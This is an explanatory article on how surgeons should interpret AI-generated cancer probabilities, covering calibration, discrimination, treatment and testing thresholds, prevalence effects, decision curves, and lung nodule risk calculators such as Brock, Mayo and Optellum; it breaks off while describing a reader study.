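# AI cancer probabilities in surgical decisions: what a 60% or 99% output should change, and who is responsible

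## What a 60% or 99% cancer probability means and when it justifies an operation

Medical researchers now build many computer models that estimate how likely a tumour, nodule or other lesion is to be cancer. The inputs can include a scan, a microscope image, blood tests and the patient's age, and the output is usually a single probability between 0 and 100%. Some of these models are regression equations with a handful of inputs and others are deep neural networks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) treats both kinds as predictive AI, since a doctor needs to know the same things about the probability in either case.

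Surgeons see AI cancer probabilities when deciding whether to operate, wait, or take a biopsy (a small sample of tissue for a pathologist to examine). One psychological risk is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to abandon a correct judgement because of it. If something goes wrong, a court measures the surgeon against the standard of care, which is the care that a reasonably competent practitioner of the same specialty would give in the same circumstances. Both ideas are hard to apply without knowing how reliable the probability was.

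If a model is calibrated, its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 60 in 100 lesions with an output of 60% are cancer. A surgeon who operates on 100 of these lesions will perform about 40 benign resections, which are operations for suspected cancer that remove tissue without cancer in it. Operating on 100 lesions with an output of 99% leads to about one. The 40 benign resections are expected at a probability of 60%, so they don't show that anyone misread the model.

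### Why a good ranking does not make 60% true

Developers tend to describe a model's performance by its discrimination, or how well it ranks cancers above benign lesions. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher number than a randomly chosen benign lesion. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

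The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) demonstrate this in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* by dividing every prediction by ten. The order and the AUC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer is now told that his risk is 4%, and he will probably decline a biopsy.

Models in real use have shown a milder form of the same fault. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2–2011 and NICE Framingham, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. Framingham ranked patients very slightly better (AUC 0.776, against 0.771 for QRISK2) but overestimated their risk. At the traditional 20% cut-off for preventive treatment, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men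 aged 35 to 74, while QRISK2 would select 110.

A model can also underestimate the probability of cancer. The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster and colleagues tested it on data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The AUC was 0.91, which is very good, but the group contained 23% more cancers than the model's probabilities added up to.

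### How researchers check calibration

The most direct check is a calibration plot. Researchers take patients whose diagnosis is known, group them by predicted probability, and plot each group's average prediction against the share who had cancer. Some draw a smoothed curve instead of grouping patients. A calibrated model gives a line close to the diagonal. The ADNEX curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so its predictions were too low at almost every predicted probability.

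Two numbers summarise the shape of the plot. Both come from fitting a straight line on the scale of log-odds (the odds of 60% are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that):

log-odds of cancer = a + b × log-odds of the predicted probability

To find the calibration intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates a. The target is 0, and a positive value means that the predictions are too low on average. To find the calibration slope, the analyst lets b vary. The target is 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too close to 0% and 100%. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93. An intercept of 0.81 multiplies the odds by about 2.25, so with that correction alone, an output of 60% meant a probability of roughly 77%. A low slope matters more at the top of the range. With a slope of 0.7 and no other fault, an output of 60% would mean 57%, a small difference,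 but 99% would mean 96%, and benign resections would rise from one to four per hundred operations.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for benign), averaged over all patients, so lower is better. An output of 99% scores 0.0001 if the lesion is cancer and 0.98 if it is benign, while an output of 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. But the score mixes calibration with discrimination, and it depends on how common cancer is. A model that gave every patient the average rate could not distinguish cancers from benign lesions, yet it would score 0.25 where half the lesions are cancer and 0.09 where a tenth are.

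Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between prediction and frequency across the groups in the plot, with larger groups counting for more. Suppose 100 lesions have an average output of 60% and 50 are cancer, and another 100 have an average output of 99% and 95 are cancer. The gaps are 10 and 4 percentage points, so the ECE is 7 points. ECE doesn't show whether the model's outputs were too high or too low, and it changes with how the analyst divides the lesions into groups. Van Calster and colleagues therefore regard the plot, with confidence intervals, as the key tool. A surgeon who can ask a manufacturer for only one thing should probably ask for this plot.

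A reliable calibration plot needs many patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 with the disease and 200 without, and many studies fall far short. *Development and validation of a multimodal predictive model* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for thyroid nodules that uses CT measurements, blood tests and age, with 52 patients held back to check it. All 17 nodules above the strictest cut-off, a predicted probability of about 70%, were malignant, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to 82%. If the true rate were 90%, all 17 would still be malignant about one time in six, so this result cannot distinguish a true rate of 99% from one of 90%.

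If a model is moderately calibrated, 60 of 100 lesions with a 60% output are cancer. Strong calibration would require predicted and actual rates to match for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unattainable in practice. A model can therefore be right about its 60% group as a whole but too high for the younger patients in the group and too low for the older ones. Separate calibration plots for subgroups reveal some of these errors.

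*From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, reports that 95% of studies of ultrasound AI for pelvic cancers had a high risk of bias. The studies often did not assess calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual cancer rates, and only five tested their models on data from outside the original setting.

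### Why a neural network's raw score is not yet a probability

The last layer of a neural network produces a score, called the logit, that can take any value. A fixed formula then converts the logit to a number between 0 and 1. Software can display that number as a probability, but the formula doesn't ensure that 60% of patients with an output of 0.6 have cancer.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a 5-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network designed in 2016 on the same set of images. The older network's average confidence matched its accuracy, while the newer one was more accurate but considerably too confident. They tentatively attribute this overconfidence to the training procedure, which penalises a network more when it assigns a lower probability to the right answer. Once a large network classifies nearly all its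 training examples correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, so training keeps pushing its confidence up. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

Developers usually correct miscalibrated probabilities by fitting a second, much smaller model to the scores. In Platt scaling, the developer uses cases not used in training to learn two numbers, a and b, that convert the score z into a calibrated probability σ(az + b), where σ is the formula that squeezes any score into the range between 0 and 1. Temperature scaling learns only one number. Neither method ordinarily changes how cases are ranked, so the AUC stays the same.

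These experiments used everyday classification tasks and networks that are now old. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined later designs and found that the models best calibrated on familiar data were also best calibrated on a range of unfamiliar data. This is mildly encouraging, but even the best-calibrated model may not be accurate enough in its probabilities for surgery. The correction that Guo and colleagues recommend also assumes that future cases come from the same population as the cases used to fit it, so a hospital with different patients has to check the calibration again.

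### The treatment threshold

Suppose that 60% really does mean 60%. Whether to operate then depends on what is at stake. Let B be the net benefit of operating on a cancer, compared with not operating on it. Let H be the net harm of operating on a benign lesion: pain, complications, lost tissue, weeks of recovery. The two need a common unit, such as months of healthy life. If p is the probability of cancer, the surgeon gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. Operating does more good than harm when

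p × B > (1 − p) × H

and this rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H), which shows that the threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H.

If treating a cancer does four times as much good as removing a benign lesion does harm (B = 4H), the threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and both the 60% and 99% lesions exceed it. Operating on 100 lesions at 60% would produce 60 × 4 = 240 units of benefit and 40 units of harm. If the harm is four times the benefit (H = 4B), the threshold is 80% and only the 99% lesion exceeds it. Operating on the same 100 lesions would then produce 60 units of benefit and 40 × 4 = 160 units of harm. Harm this large relative to benefit seems most plausible for dangerous operations on slow-growing tumours.

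A cancer probability of 50% is not a special threshold for operating. A surgeon can be right to remove a lesion that is probably benign or to leave one that is probably cancer.

Specialists disagree on the ratio of benefit to harm even for one well-defined decision. ADNEX helps gynaecologists choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and a commonly recommended threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. But Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. A 5% threshold implies that the benefit of advanced surgery on a cancer is nineteen times the harm of advanced surgery on a benign tumour, while a 40% threshold implies that it is one and a half times.

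Djulbegovic and colleagues concede that doctors have made little use of the formula, because its thresholds have typically looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. One explanation is that people do not weigh outcomes by probability the way the formula does, and give extra weight to the regret they expect to feel. Another is that analysts have applied the formula to conditions whose definition already includes the outcome that treatment should prevent, which counts the outcome twice. The second problem does not arise when a pathologist diagnoses cancer under a microscope, because that diagnosis does not depend on what happens to the patient later. The first is a real gap between the formula and practice, but it is not obvious that practice is right.

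B also depends on the alternative to operating now. If that is a repeat scan in three months, with surgery if the lesion has grown, then B is only the advantage of operating now rather than later. This advantage may be small for a slow-growing tumour, and a smaller B raises the threshold for operating.

### When a biopsy should come first

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added testing to the choice and derived two limits on the probability of disease. The doctor should test only between these limits, where the result could change the decision and the test is worth its risk. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower limit and treat above the upper one.

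Suppose a biopsy has a sensitivity of 90% (it detects 90 of 100 cancers) and a specificity of 95% (it clears 95 of 100 benign lesions). Among 100 lesions that each have a 60% probability of cancer, it will flag 54 of the 60 cancers and 2 of the 40 benign lesions. A positive result therefore raises the probability of cancer from 60% to 96% (54 of 56), and a negative result lowers it to 14% (6 of 44).

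Among 1,000 lesions at 99%, the biopsy misses 99 of the 990 cancers and correctly clears nine or ten of the ten benign lesions. About 108 results are negative, and 99 of those are wrong, so a lesion with a negative biopsy still has a 91% chance of being cancer. A surgeon with a threshold of 20% or 80% should operate whatever the result, so the biopsy cannot help decide whether to operate. A negative result would change the decision only if the threshold were above 91%, which means a harm more than ten times the benefit.

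The same arithmetic gives the limits of the testing range. The range narrows if the biopsy itself can cause harm, such as bleeding or delay.

| Treatment threshold | Testing range if the biopsy is harmless | Testing range if the biopsy does a tenth of the harm of a benign resection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (B = 4H) | 1% to 70% | 4% to 63% |
| 80% (H = 4B) | 18% to 97% | 55% to 87% |

The 60% lesion falls inside all four ranges and the 99% lesion falls outside all of them. But in the top row, where B = 4H, the case for a biopsy at 60% is much weaker than it looks. Operating on all 100 lesions yields a net benefit of 200 units (240 less 40), while taking a biopsy first and operating on the 56 positives yields 214. The biopsy spares 38 people an unnecessary operation but misses six cancers, each of which does as much harm as four benign resections. The gain is 0.14 units per patient, so if the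 biopsy does more than about a seventh of the harm of a benign resection, going straight to surgery is better. When surgery is the dangerous option (H = 4B), the surgeon would otherwise leave all 100 lesions alone, and the biopsy is clearly worthwhile.

This calculation understates the value of a biopsy by assuming that missed cancers are never found later, although follow-up would catch some of them. It also assumes that the biopsy and the model make their mistakes independently and that a biopsy always gives an answer, which both overstate its value. Zhang and colleagues note that 20% to 30% of needle biopsies of thyroid nodules are indeterminate. Many patients with indeterminate results have surgery to get a diagnosis, and most of their nodules turn out to be benign.

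A surgeon may still want tissue from the 99% lesion to help choose the treatment. A pathologist can identify the tumour's type, its grade and sometimes its molecular markers, which bear on how much tissue to remove, whether to give drugs or radiation before the operation, and whether surgery is the right treatment. For example, doctors usually treat lymphoma with drugs rather than surgery.

### The same output in another clinic

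Whether a model is calibrated depends on the population it is used in. Suppose a model is calibrated at a referral centre where half of the lesions are cancer, so the odds of cancer are 1 to 1 before anyone runs the model. An output of 60% means odds of 3 to 2, so that output must be 1.5 times as common among cancers as among benign lesions. This factor, called the likelihood ratio, is 99 for an output of 99%.

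In a clinic where a tenth of the lesions are cancer, the odds of cancer before the model is used are 1 to 9. If the likelihood ratios hold, an output of 60% now means odds of 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%, and an output of 99% means odds of 99 to 9, or about 92%. The model still displays 60% and 99%. With a threshold of 20%, a lesion with the 60% output no longer justifies an operation, and operating on 100 lesions with the 99% output now removes about eight benign lesions instead of one.

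In the thyroid study, for example, 87 of the 172 patients had malignant nodules, while Zhang and colleagues put the share among thyroid nodules in general at 5% to 10%. The study's share is higher partly because it included only patients who had a tissue diagnosis from surgery or biopsy, at a hospital that receives suspicious cases from elsewhere. By the same reasoning as above, a 60% output from this model would mean a 7% to 14% chance of cancer for an ordinary nodule. The researchers acknowledge the problem and write that nobody should use the model for clinical decisions until tests in outside groups confirm its performance, but they have also put a working calculator on the web.

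Correcting for prevalence can make predictions worse, because the likelihood ratios do not always hold in a new group of patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that was developed with patients of whom 31% had the disease. Other researchers then tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The higher prevalence alone would have made the predictions too low, but they were too high (calibration intercept −1.04) and too extreme (calibration slope 0.63). A correction for prevalence would have raised them further, whereas refitting the model to the local patients improved them.

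### Net benefit and decision curves

A surgeon has one patient to decide about. A hospital that is considering a model wants to know whether decisions across all its patients would improve. Discrimination and calibration do not answer that by themselves, since neither takes account of what the errors cost. Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure that does in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For a threshold t and n patients,

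net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

True positives are cancers with a predicted probability at or above the threshold, and false positives are benign lesions at or above it. The last factor is the odds at the threshold, which equals H/B, so each unneeded treatment lowers the total in proportion to its harm. At a threshold of 10%, the factor is 1/9.

In the ADNEX data, 578 of the 894 women had a predicted cancer probability of at least 10%. Of these, 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Advanced surgery for the 578 would give a net benefit of 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.44. Advanced surgery for all 894 would give 434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9, or 0.43, and advanced surgery for none would give 0.

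The model's lead of 0.01 over treating everybody looks more substantial when converted into operations. Using the model would spare 296 women with benign tumours the larger procedure, but it would miss 20 cancers. At a threshold of 10%, one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, so the 20 missed cancers offset 180 of the spared operations. That leaves 116, or about 13 for every 100 women. The advantage is real but modest, despite the model's AUC of 0.91, because half the women in this group have cancer and operating on everybody is already a fairly sensible policy at that threshold.

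A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the lines for treating all patients and treating none. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either at thresholds from 5% to 40%. But Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate model that did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer. They also warn investigators against the common mistake of finding the thresholds where a model performs best and telling doctors to use those. The threshold has to be chosen based on the harms and benefits, before anyone looks at the curve.

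Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a prediction model can make patients worse off even if its discrimination or calibration stays good after it enters use, because its predictions can be self-fulfilling. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients do badly and the prediction looks correct. The danger is greater for forecasts of survival than for diagnosis, where a pathologist can settle the question, but only if tissue is taken from the lesion.

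### What the number leaves out

A probability of cancer does not indicate how dangerous the cancer would be. Some tumours would never have caused the patient problems, and removing one brings the harms of surgery without the benefit. If half of the cancers in the earlier B = 4H case are harmless, the average benefit of operating on a cancer falls from 4H to 1.5H, and the threshold doubles from 20% to 40%. The 60% lesion is still above the threshold, but by 20 percentage points instead of 40. This is why the prostate models that Vickers and colleagues discuss predict high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment, instead of any cancer.

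Fitness for surgery affects both H and B. Heart or lung disease makes the operation riskier, which raises H. A short life expectancy from other causes lowers B because the patient has less time to benefit. An 85-year-old with heart failure and a healthy 50-year-old can both have a 60% probability of cancer and need different advice. Fixed cut-offs, such as those in lung nodule guidelines, have to be based on values of H and B for a typical patient.

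The patient's own preferences matter just as much. Vickers and colleagues describe a man with school-age children who wants any lethal cancer found while it is curable, and another who dislikes invasive procedures and would accept one only if the risk of cancer were high. Djulbegovic and colleagues include such preferences in the threshold by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight a patient gives it relative to the harm of the disease. Suppose an operation does one unit of harm to everyone who has it and prevents five units of harm in those with cancer. For a patient who weighs the two harms equally, B is 4, H is 1 and the threshold is 20%. For a patient who gives the harm of surgery four times as much weight, B is 1, H is 4 and the threshold is 80%. These are the two cases worked out earlier, and both can arise from the same operation on the same lesion. If the lesion has a 60%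 probability of cancer and no biopsy is possible, the first patient should have the surgery and the second should decline it.

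## Lung nodules: fixed probability cut-offs for scanning, biopsy and surgery

A lung nodule is a rounded spot, at most 3 cm across, on a CT scan of the chest. Most are scars, patches of infection or other benign tissue. *Pulmonary nodules* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24% of the CT scans in the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial in heavy smokers, were positive, and more than 96% of those were false positives. The rest were mostly lung cancers, which surgeons can often cure while they are still small.

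A doctor can repeat the CT after some months to see whether the nodule has grown, order a PET scan, take a needle biopsy, or send the patient for surgery. For a PET scan, staff inject a mildly radioactive sugar that cancers tend to absorb faster than benign tissue. Surgery often starts with a wedge resection, in which the surgeon removes the nodule and a small piece of lung around it. A pathologist examines the tissue while the patient is still under anaesthetic, and if it is cancerous, the surgeon usually goes on to remove the whole lobe. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted risk stratification of indeterminate pulmonary nodules* (Godfrey, Leech and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk of death at 0.8% for a wedge resection and 2.2% for removal of a lobe.

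Two widely used guidelines tie these options to fixed probabilities of cancer. The American College of Chest Physicians published its version as Gould, Donington and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Individuals With Pulmonary Nodules*, and the British Thoracic Society followed in 2015. Fernandes and Bade (2025), in *Is This Calculator Broken?*, summarise the cut-offs, which researchers were still using in 2025 and 2026:

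| Usual next step | American College of Chest Physicians | British Thoracic Society |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat CT scans | below 5% | below 10% |
| PET scan, possibly a needle biopsy | 5% to 65% | 10% to 70% |
| Surgery or another treatment | above 65% | above 70% |

The American cut-offs of 5% and 65% make more sense as the two ends of a testing range. If 65% were a treatment threshold, removing a benign nodule would have to do nearly twice as much harm as removing a cancer does good, which is hard to believe for a fit patient. In the earlier example, an operation that does four times as much good in cancer as harm in benign disease had a testing range of 4% to 63%. The close match is partly luck, since the biopsy in that example was hypothetical.

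*Decision Making in Patients with Pulmonary Nodules* (Ost and Gould, 2012) recommends that doctors weigh the benefit of surgery against its harm after estimating the probability of cancer. Fixed cut-offs largely replace this weighing.

### The Mayo, Brock and Herder models

Doctors can estimate the probability of cancer by judgement or with a calculator. The three calculators that matter most here are regression equations, which are much simpler than neural networks, and each was developed on data from a different kind of patient.

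Researchers at the Mayo Clinic built the oldest one from 629 patients whom the clinic saw between 1984 and 1986, each with a single nodule of 4 to 30 mm. In that group, 23% of the nodules were malignant. The inputs are age, smoking, an earlier cancer outside the chest, the nodule's diameter, whether it has spiculation (spiky edges) and whether it is in an upper lobe. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules*, give the formula:

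log-odds of cancer = −6.8272 + 0.0391 × age + 0.7917 (if the patient has smoked) + 1.3388 (if there was an earlier cancer) + 0.1274 × diameter in mm + 1.0407 (if spiculated) + 0.7838 (if in an upper lobe)

The Brock model comes from lung cancer screening in Canada. Its developers used data from 1,871 current and former smokers with 7,008 nodules, and the cancer rate was only 5.5%. The model has nine inputs. Four describe the patient (age, sex, family history of lung cancer, and emphysema, which is lung damage common in smokers) and five describe the nodule (size, type, location, spiculation and the number of nodules on the scan). The type can be solid, ground-glass (a hazy patch through which blood vessels are still visible) or part-solid (a mixture of the two).

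The Herder model is for use after a PET scan. It combines a Mayo-type probability with a visual grade of how bright the nodule looks on the scan. Its developers used data from only 106 patients, all referred to specialists with a nodule that nobody had been able to classify, and Ye and colleagues caution that it is not for first-line screening.

### One patient at 6%, 62% and 99%

*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence generated Brock score to determine malignancy risk* (Long, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) gives example Brock probabilities of cancer. A 70-year-old woman with emphysema and a family history of lung cancer has a probability of 6% if her scan shows a single 8 mm ground-glass nodule, without spiculation and outside the upper lobes. Her probability is 62% if the scan shows a single 13 mm part-solid nodule, spiculated and in an upper lobe. A 60-year-old man with the same 13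 mm nodule but no emphysema or family history has a probability of 26%.

The Mayo formula gives somewhat different probabilities. If the woman has smoked and has never had cancer, her two nodules have probabilities of 9% and 55%. A man with the same history gets 45% instead of 26%, because the formula has no inputs for sex, emphysema or family history. The choice of calculator alone can therefore change a patient's probability by nearly 20 percentage points.

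Going by the cut-offs alone, the woman at 6% would have a PET scan or biopsy under the American guideline and repeat CT scans under the British one. At 62% she would need more tests before surgery under both, though she is only three points below the American cut-off for surgery, a gap that measurement error alone could close. Long and colleagues cite a study in which one reader's measurements of small lesions varied by up to 20% between scans taken less than 15 minutes apart. In the Mayo formula, a 20% error in diameter would change her 55% to 46% or 63%.

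Her nodule is also part-solid. Creamer, Horst and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of volume and diameter thresholds in malignancy prediction of solid nodules*, point out that all the major guidelines recommend a different approach for nodules that are not fully solid. Doctors usually repeat the CT after about three months, because many of these nodules turn out to be inflammation and disappear. Li, Salehjahromi and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, cite a figure of 70% for the share of part-solid nodules found at screening that disappear. Of 100 nodules like hers, 62 are cancer and 38 are benign. If 70% of the benign ones disappeared and all the cancers stayed, about 11 benign nodules would be left, and about 84% of the remaining nodules would be cancer. The true rise is probably smaller, since benign nodules that look this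 suspicious may be less likely to disappear. Still, if her nodule is there after a few months, her probability of cancer could be above both upper cut-offs without a needle biopsy or a PET scan.

Suppose instead that her 62% nodule is solid, so the usual pathway applies. Under the British guideline, a Brock score of at least 10% in a nodule this size leads to a PET scan. Doctors then recalculate the probability with the Herder model and compare the new figure with 70%. Godfrey and colleagues assume that 89% of malignant nodules and 23% of benign ones light up on PET. On those figures, a bright nodule raises her probability from 62% to 86%, and a dark one lowers it to 19%. At 86% the surgeon can reasonably offer an operation, while at 19% a biopsy is the natural next step.

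A doctor following the American guideline could also go straight to a needle biopsy. In Godfrey and colleagues' figures, a biopsy gives a diagnosis for 92% of malignant nodules but only 56% of benign ones. Among 100 patients with a 62% probability of cancer, about 78 would get a diagnosis and 22 would not. Five of those 22 would have cancer, so a patient whose biopsy gives no diagnosis still has about a 23% probability of cancer and needs another biopsy, an operation or close follow-up.

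At 99%, a negative PET scan would lower the probability only to 93%, and a nondiagnostic biopsy only to 95%. Both are well above the 65% and 70% cut-offs for surgery, so the patient has the operation if she is fit for it and wants it. PET is then mainly used to look for cancer that has spread, which could rule out surgery. A biopsy is still useful if she is going to have radiotherapy or drugs instead, because there will be no surgical specimen to confirm the diagnosis.

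Lung calculators hardly ever produce 99%. The Mayo formula gives 98.6% to an 85-year-old smoker with an earlier cancer and a 30 mm spiculated nodule in an upper lobe, which is close to the worst case it allows. In *Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules*, Piskorski, Debic and colleagues (2025) calculated Brock probabilities for 422 nodules at a hospital in Heidelberg, and the highest was 79.6%. A surgeon who sees 99% next to a lung nodule should ask which model produced it and whether it is a calibrated probability.

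The Brock and Mayo calculators also have no input for nodule growth, which the doctor may know about. Guideline Central's summary of the American recommendations, *Evaluation Of Individuals With Pulmonary Nodules* (2013), puts the review of earlier scans first, and a solid nodule that has been stable for at least two years generally needs no further tests. An old scan, even one held at another hospital, can therefore be more useful than the score.

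### How well the cut-offs work in practice

The British 10% cut-off does fairly well in screening, the setting that the Brock model was built for. Creamer and colleagues followed 11,355 people in a London screening study called SUMMIT, of whom 5,929 had a solid nodule on their first scan. Of those nodules, 228 (3.8%) proved malignant. If doctors had sent everyone with a nodule of at least 300 mm³ for further investigation, they would have referred 511 people, 152 of whom had cancer. If they had also required a Brock score of at least 10%, they would have referred about 337 people, 139 of whom had cancer. Adding the Brock score would therefore have spared about 161 people with benign nodules a PET scan, but 13 people with cancer would have had a repeat CT first, delaying their diagnosis.

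Specialist clinics differ because other doctors have already filtered the patients. Pena and colleagues tested four calculators on 1,518 patients referred for a nodule, 72% of whom had lung cancer. The Mayo model had the best AUC, a mediocre 0.74, and both Mayo and Brock were poorly calibrated. Models from Peking University and the US Department of Veterans Affairs were better calibrated, probably because more than half of the patients used to build each of them had cancer. In their editorial on this study, Fernandes and Bade suggest using one of these two in referral clinics, and keeping Mayo and Brock for nodules found in screening or community practice.

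Correcting the Brock score only for prevalence, from a cancer rate of 5.5% to 72%, would raise the woman's 62% to almost 99%, which is surely too high. Patients in referral clinics tend to have larger and more suspicious nodules, and the Brock score already takes size and appearance into account, so the correction would count those features twice.

A fixed cut-off can fail when the score is badly calibrated, as Brock was in the Heidelberg data. The average Brock probability was 11.8%, which implies about 50 cancers among the 422 nodules, but there were 105. Only one of the 105 scored above the American cut-off of 65%, so a hospital using Brock with that cut-off would send almost no one straight to surgery. The surgeons would appear cautious, but the cause would be a fault in the model. Missing records may explain some of the underestimate, since the researchers had to assume no family history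 of lung cancer for 136 of the 297 patients.

Li and colleagues tested the Brock model at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. They began with 130 patients who had lung cancer and whose nodules had been visible on earlier scans. Of these, 51 (39%) had Brock scores below 10%. This does not show that the scores were wrong, because if 1,000 people each have a 5% risk, about 50 of them will have cancer despite their low scores. The researchers also chose patients with a scan from at least a year before the diagnosis, which probably favours cancers that did not look alarming at first.

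Their other group is better evidence. Li and colleagues followed 301 patients whose nodules had not shrunk for at least three months, whether or not they had cancer. Of the 183 with scores below 10%, 24 (13%) were diagnosed with lung cancer, so those scores were too low on average. This is probably because the model's developers used nodules from a first scan, many of which later disappear, while nodules that persist are more likely to be cancer. The same reason explains the 84% calculated above. The AUC was 0.68.

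Sybil, a newer neural network that predicts future lung cancer from a single CT scan without any other information about the patient, did no better. Its AUC for cancer within a year was 0.67 in the MD Anderson group, although it had reached AUCs as high as 0.96 in earlier tests. It underestimated the risk of low-risk nodules and overestimated the risk of high-risk ones. Li and colleagues then fitted a new regression equation to their own patients, using the same inputs as Brock. Its AUC was 0.73 on patients they had held back from the fitting, though the confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.86.

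Even an accurate probability helps only if doctors act on it, and many don't seem to. Fernandes and Bade describe two studies by Tanner and colleagues of community practices, in which doctors estimated cancer risk more accurately than the calculators did. Yet the rate of surgery was similar among patients at low, intermediate and high risk. Fernandes and Bade could not tell whether the doctors were unaware of the guidelines, did not use the calculators, or thought that they did not fit their patients. A surgeon who departs from a calculator may well have judged the risk better, but a similar rate of surgery at every level of risk is hard to defend, whoever estimates the risk.

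### When AI supplies the measurements

AI can measure the nodule while the existing equation still calculates the probability of cancer. qCT, a program from the Indian company Qure.ai, finds nodules on a scan and records their size, type, location and spiculation. Long and colleagues, who include Qure.ai staff, put these measurements into the Brock model and compared the result with a Brock score based on radiologists' readings. They used data from 478 people in the National Lung Screening Trial, half of whom had cancer.

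The AUC was 0.72 with the AI measurements and 0.76 with the radiologists' readings, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). At a cut-off of 5%, the AI version flagged 164 of the 239 cancers and the standard version flagged 136. But the AI version flagged 83 of the 239 people with benign nodules, compared with 43 for the standard version.

Which version is better depends on how common cancer is. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 people with nodules have cancer, roughly the rate in the SUMMIT study. If each version's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the AI version would flag about five more cancers and about 160 more benign nodules, or 34 extra false alarms for each extra cancer. A 5% cut-off implies accepting up to 19 false alarms to find one cancer, so the radiologists' version would be better for screening. In Long and colleagues' sample, where half the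 people had cancer, the AI version is better.

The two versions put 27% of the patients on different sides of the 5% cut-off, although the equation and the patients were the same. One likely cause is that qCT found 1,638 nodules, while the radiologists had reported 821. Each patient's result was the highest score among their nodules, so finding more nodules raises the chance of a high result. Nobody checked whether the additional findings were real nodules that radiologists had missed or things like blood vessels. In 15 patients, the program found no nodule that qualified for a score, although the trial records listed at least one for each. The researchers entered these patients' probability as zero. A surgeon who receives an automated Brock score should check on the scan which nodule it refers to and whether the size and type are right.

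### Optellum's score from 1 to 10

The British company Optellum also replaces the equation, using a neural network trained on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial. A doctor clicks on the nodule, the network estimates the probability of cancer from the image alone, and the software converts it to a Lung Cancer Prediction score, a whole number from 1 to 10. The company set the scale so that each score would cover about a tenth of all nodules in a population where 30% are malignant.

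The score is easy to misread, since a 6 does not mean 60%. Piskorski and colleagues list the risk that goes with each score, and they also counted the cancers among their Heidelberg nodules:

| Score | Risk attached to the score | Nodules | Malignant | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.2% to 0.8% | 136 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 2% | 42 | 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| 6 | 15% | 44 | 6 | 14% |
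| 7 | 34% | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| 8 | 64% | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| 9 | 84% | 27 | 19 | 70% |
| 10 | 93% | 44 | 39 | 89% |

The score ranks nodules very well here, with an AUC of 0.92. None of the 136 nodules with the lowest three scores was cancer, so low scores help in deciding whom to leave alone. High scores are less reassuring for a surgeon. Fewer than half of the nodules with a score of 8, the closest match to a 60% output, were malignant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 61%, so chance is not a convincing explanation for the gap from the expected 64%. Cancer was a little less common in Heidelberg than in the population used to set the bands (25% against 30%), but adjusting for that would lower the expected rate only to about 58%.

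Piskorski and colleagues counted scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, which corresponds to the 65% cut-off. Of the 116 nodules with these scores, 37 were benign. If surgeons had removed all 116 without further tests, 32% of the operations would have removed a benign nodule.

Kim, Oke and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Assessment of Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules Detected with CT*, tested whether the score improves doctors' estimates. Six radiologists and six lung physicians each read 300 scans, half of which showed a malignant nodule. For each scan, the doctor estimated the probability of cancer on a 100-point scale and chose one of six actions, from doing nothing to surgical removal. After seeing the software's score, the doctor gave a new estimate and chose an action again.

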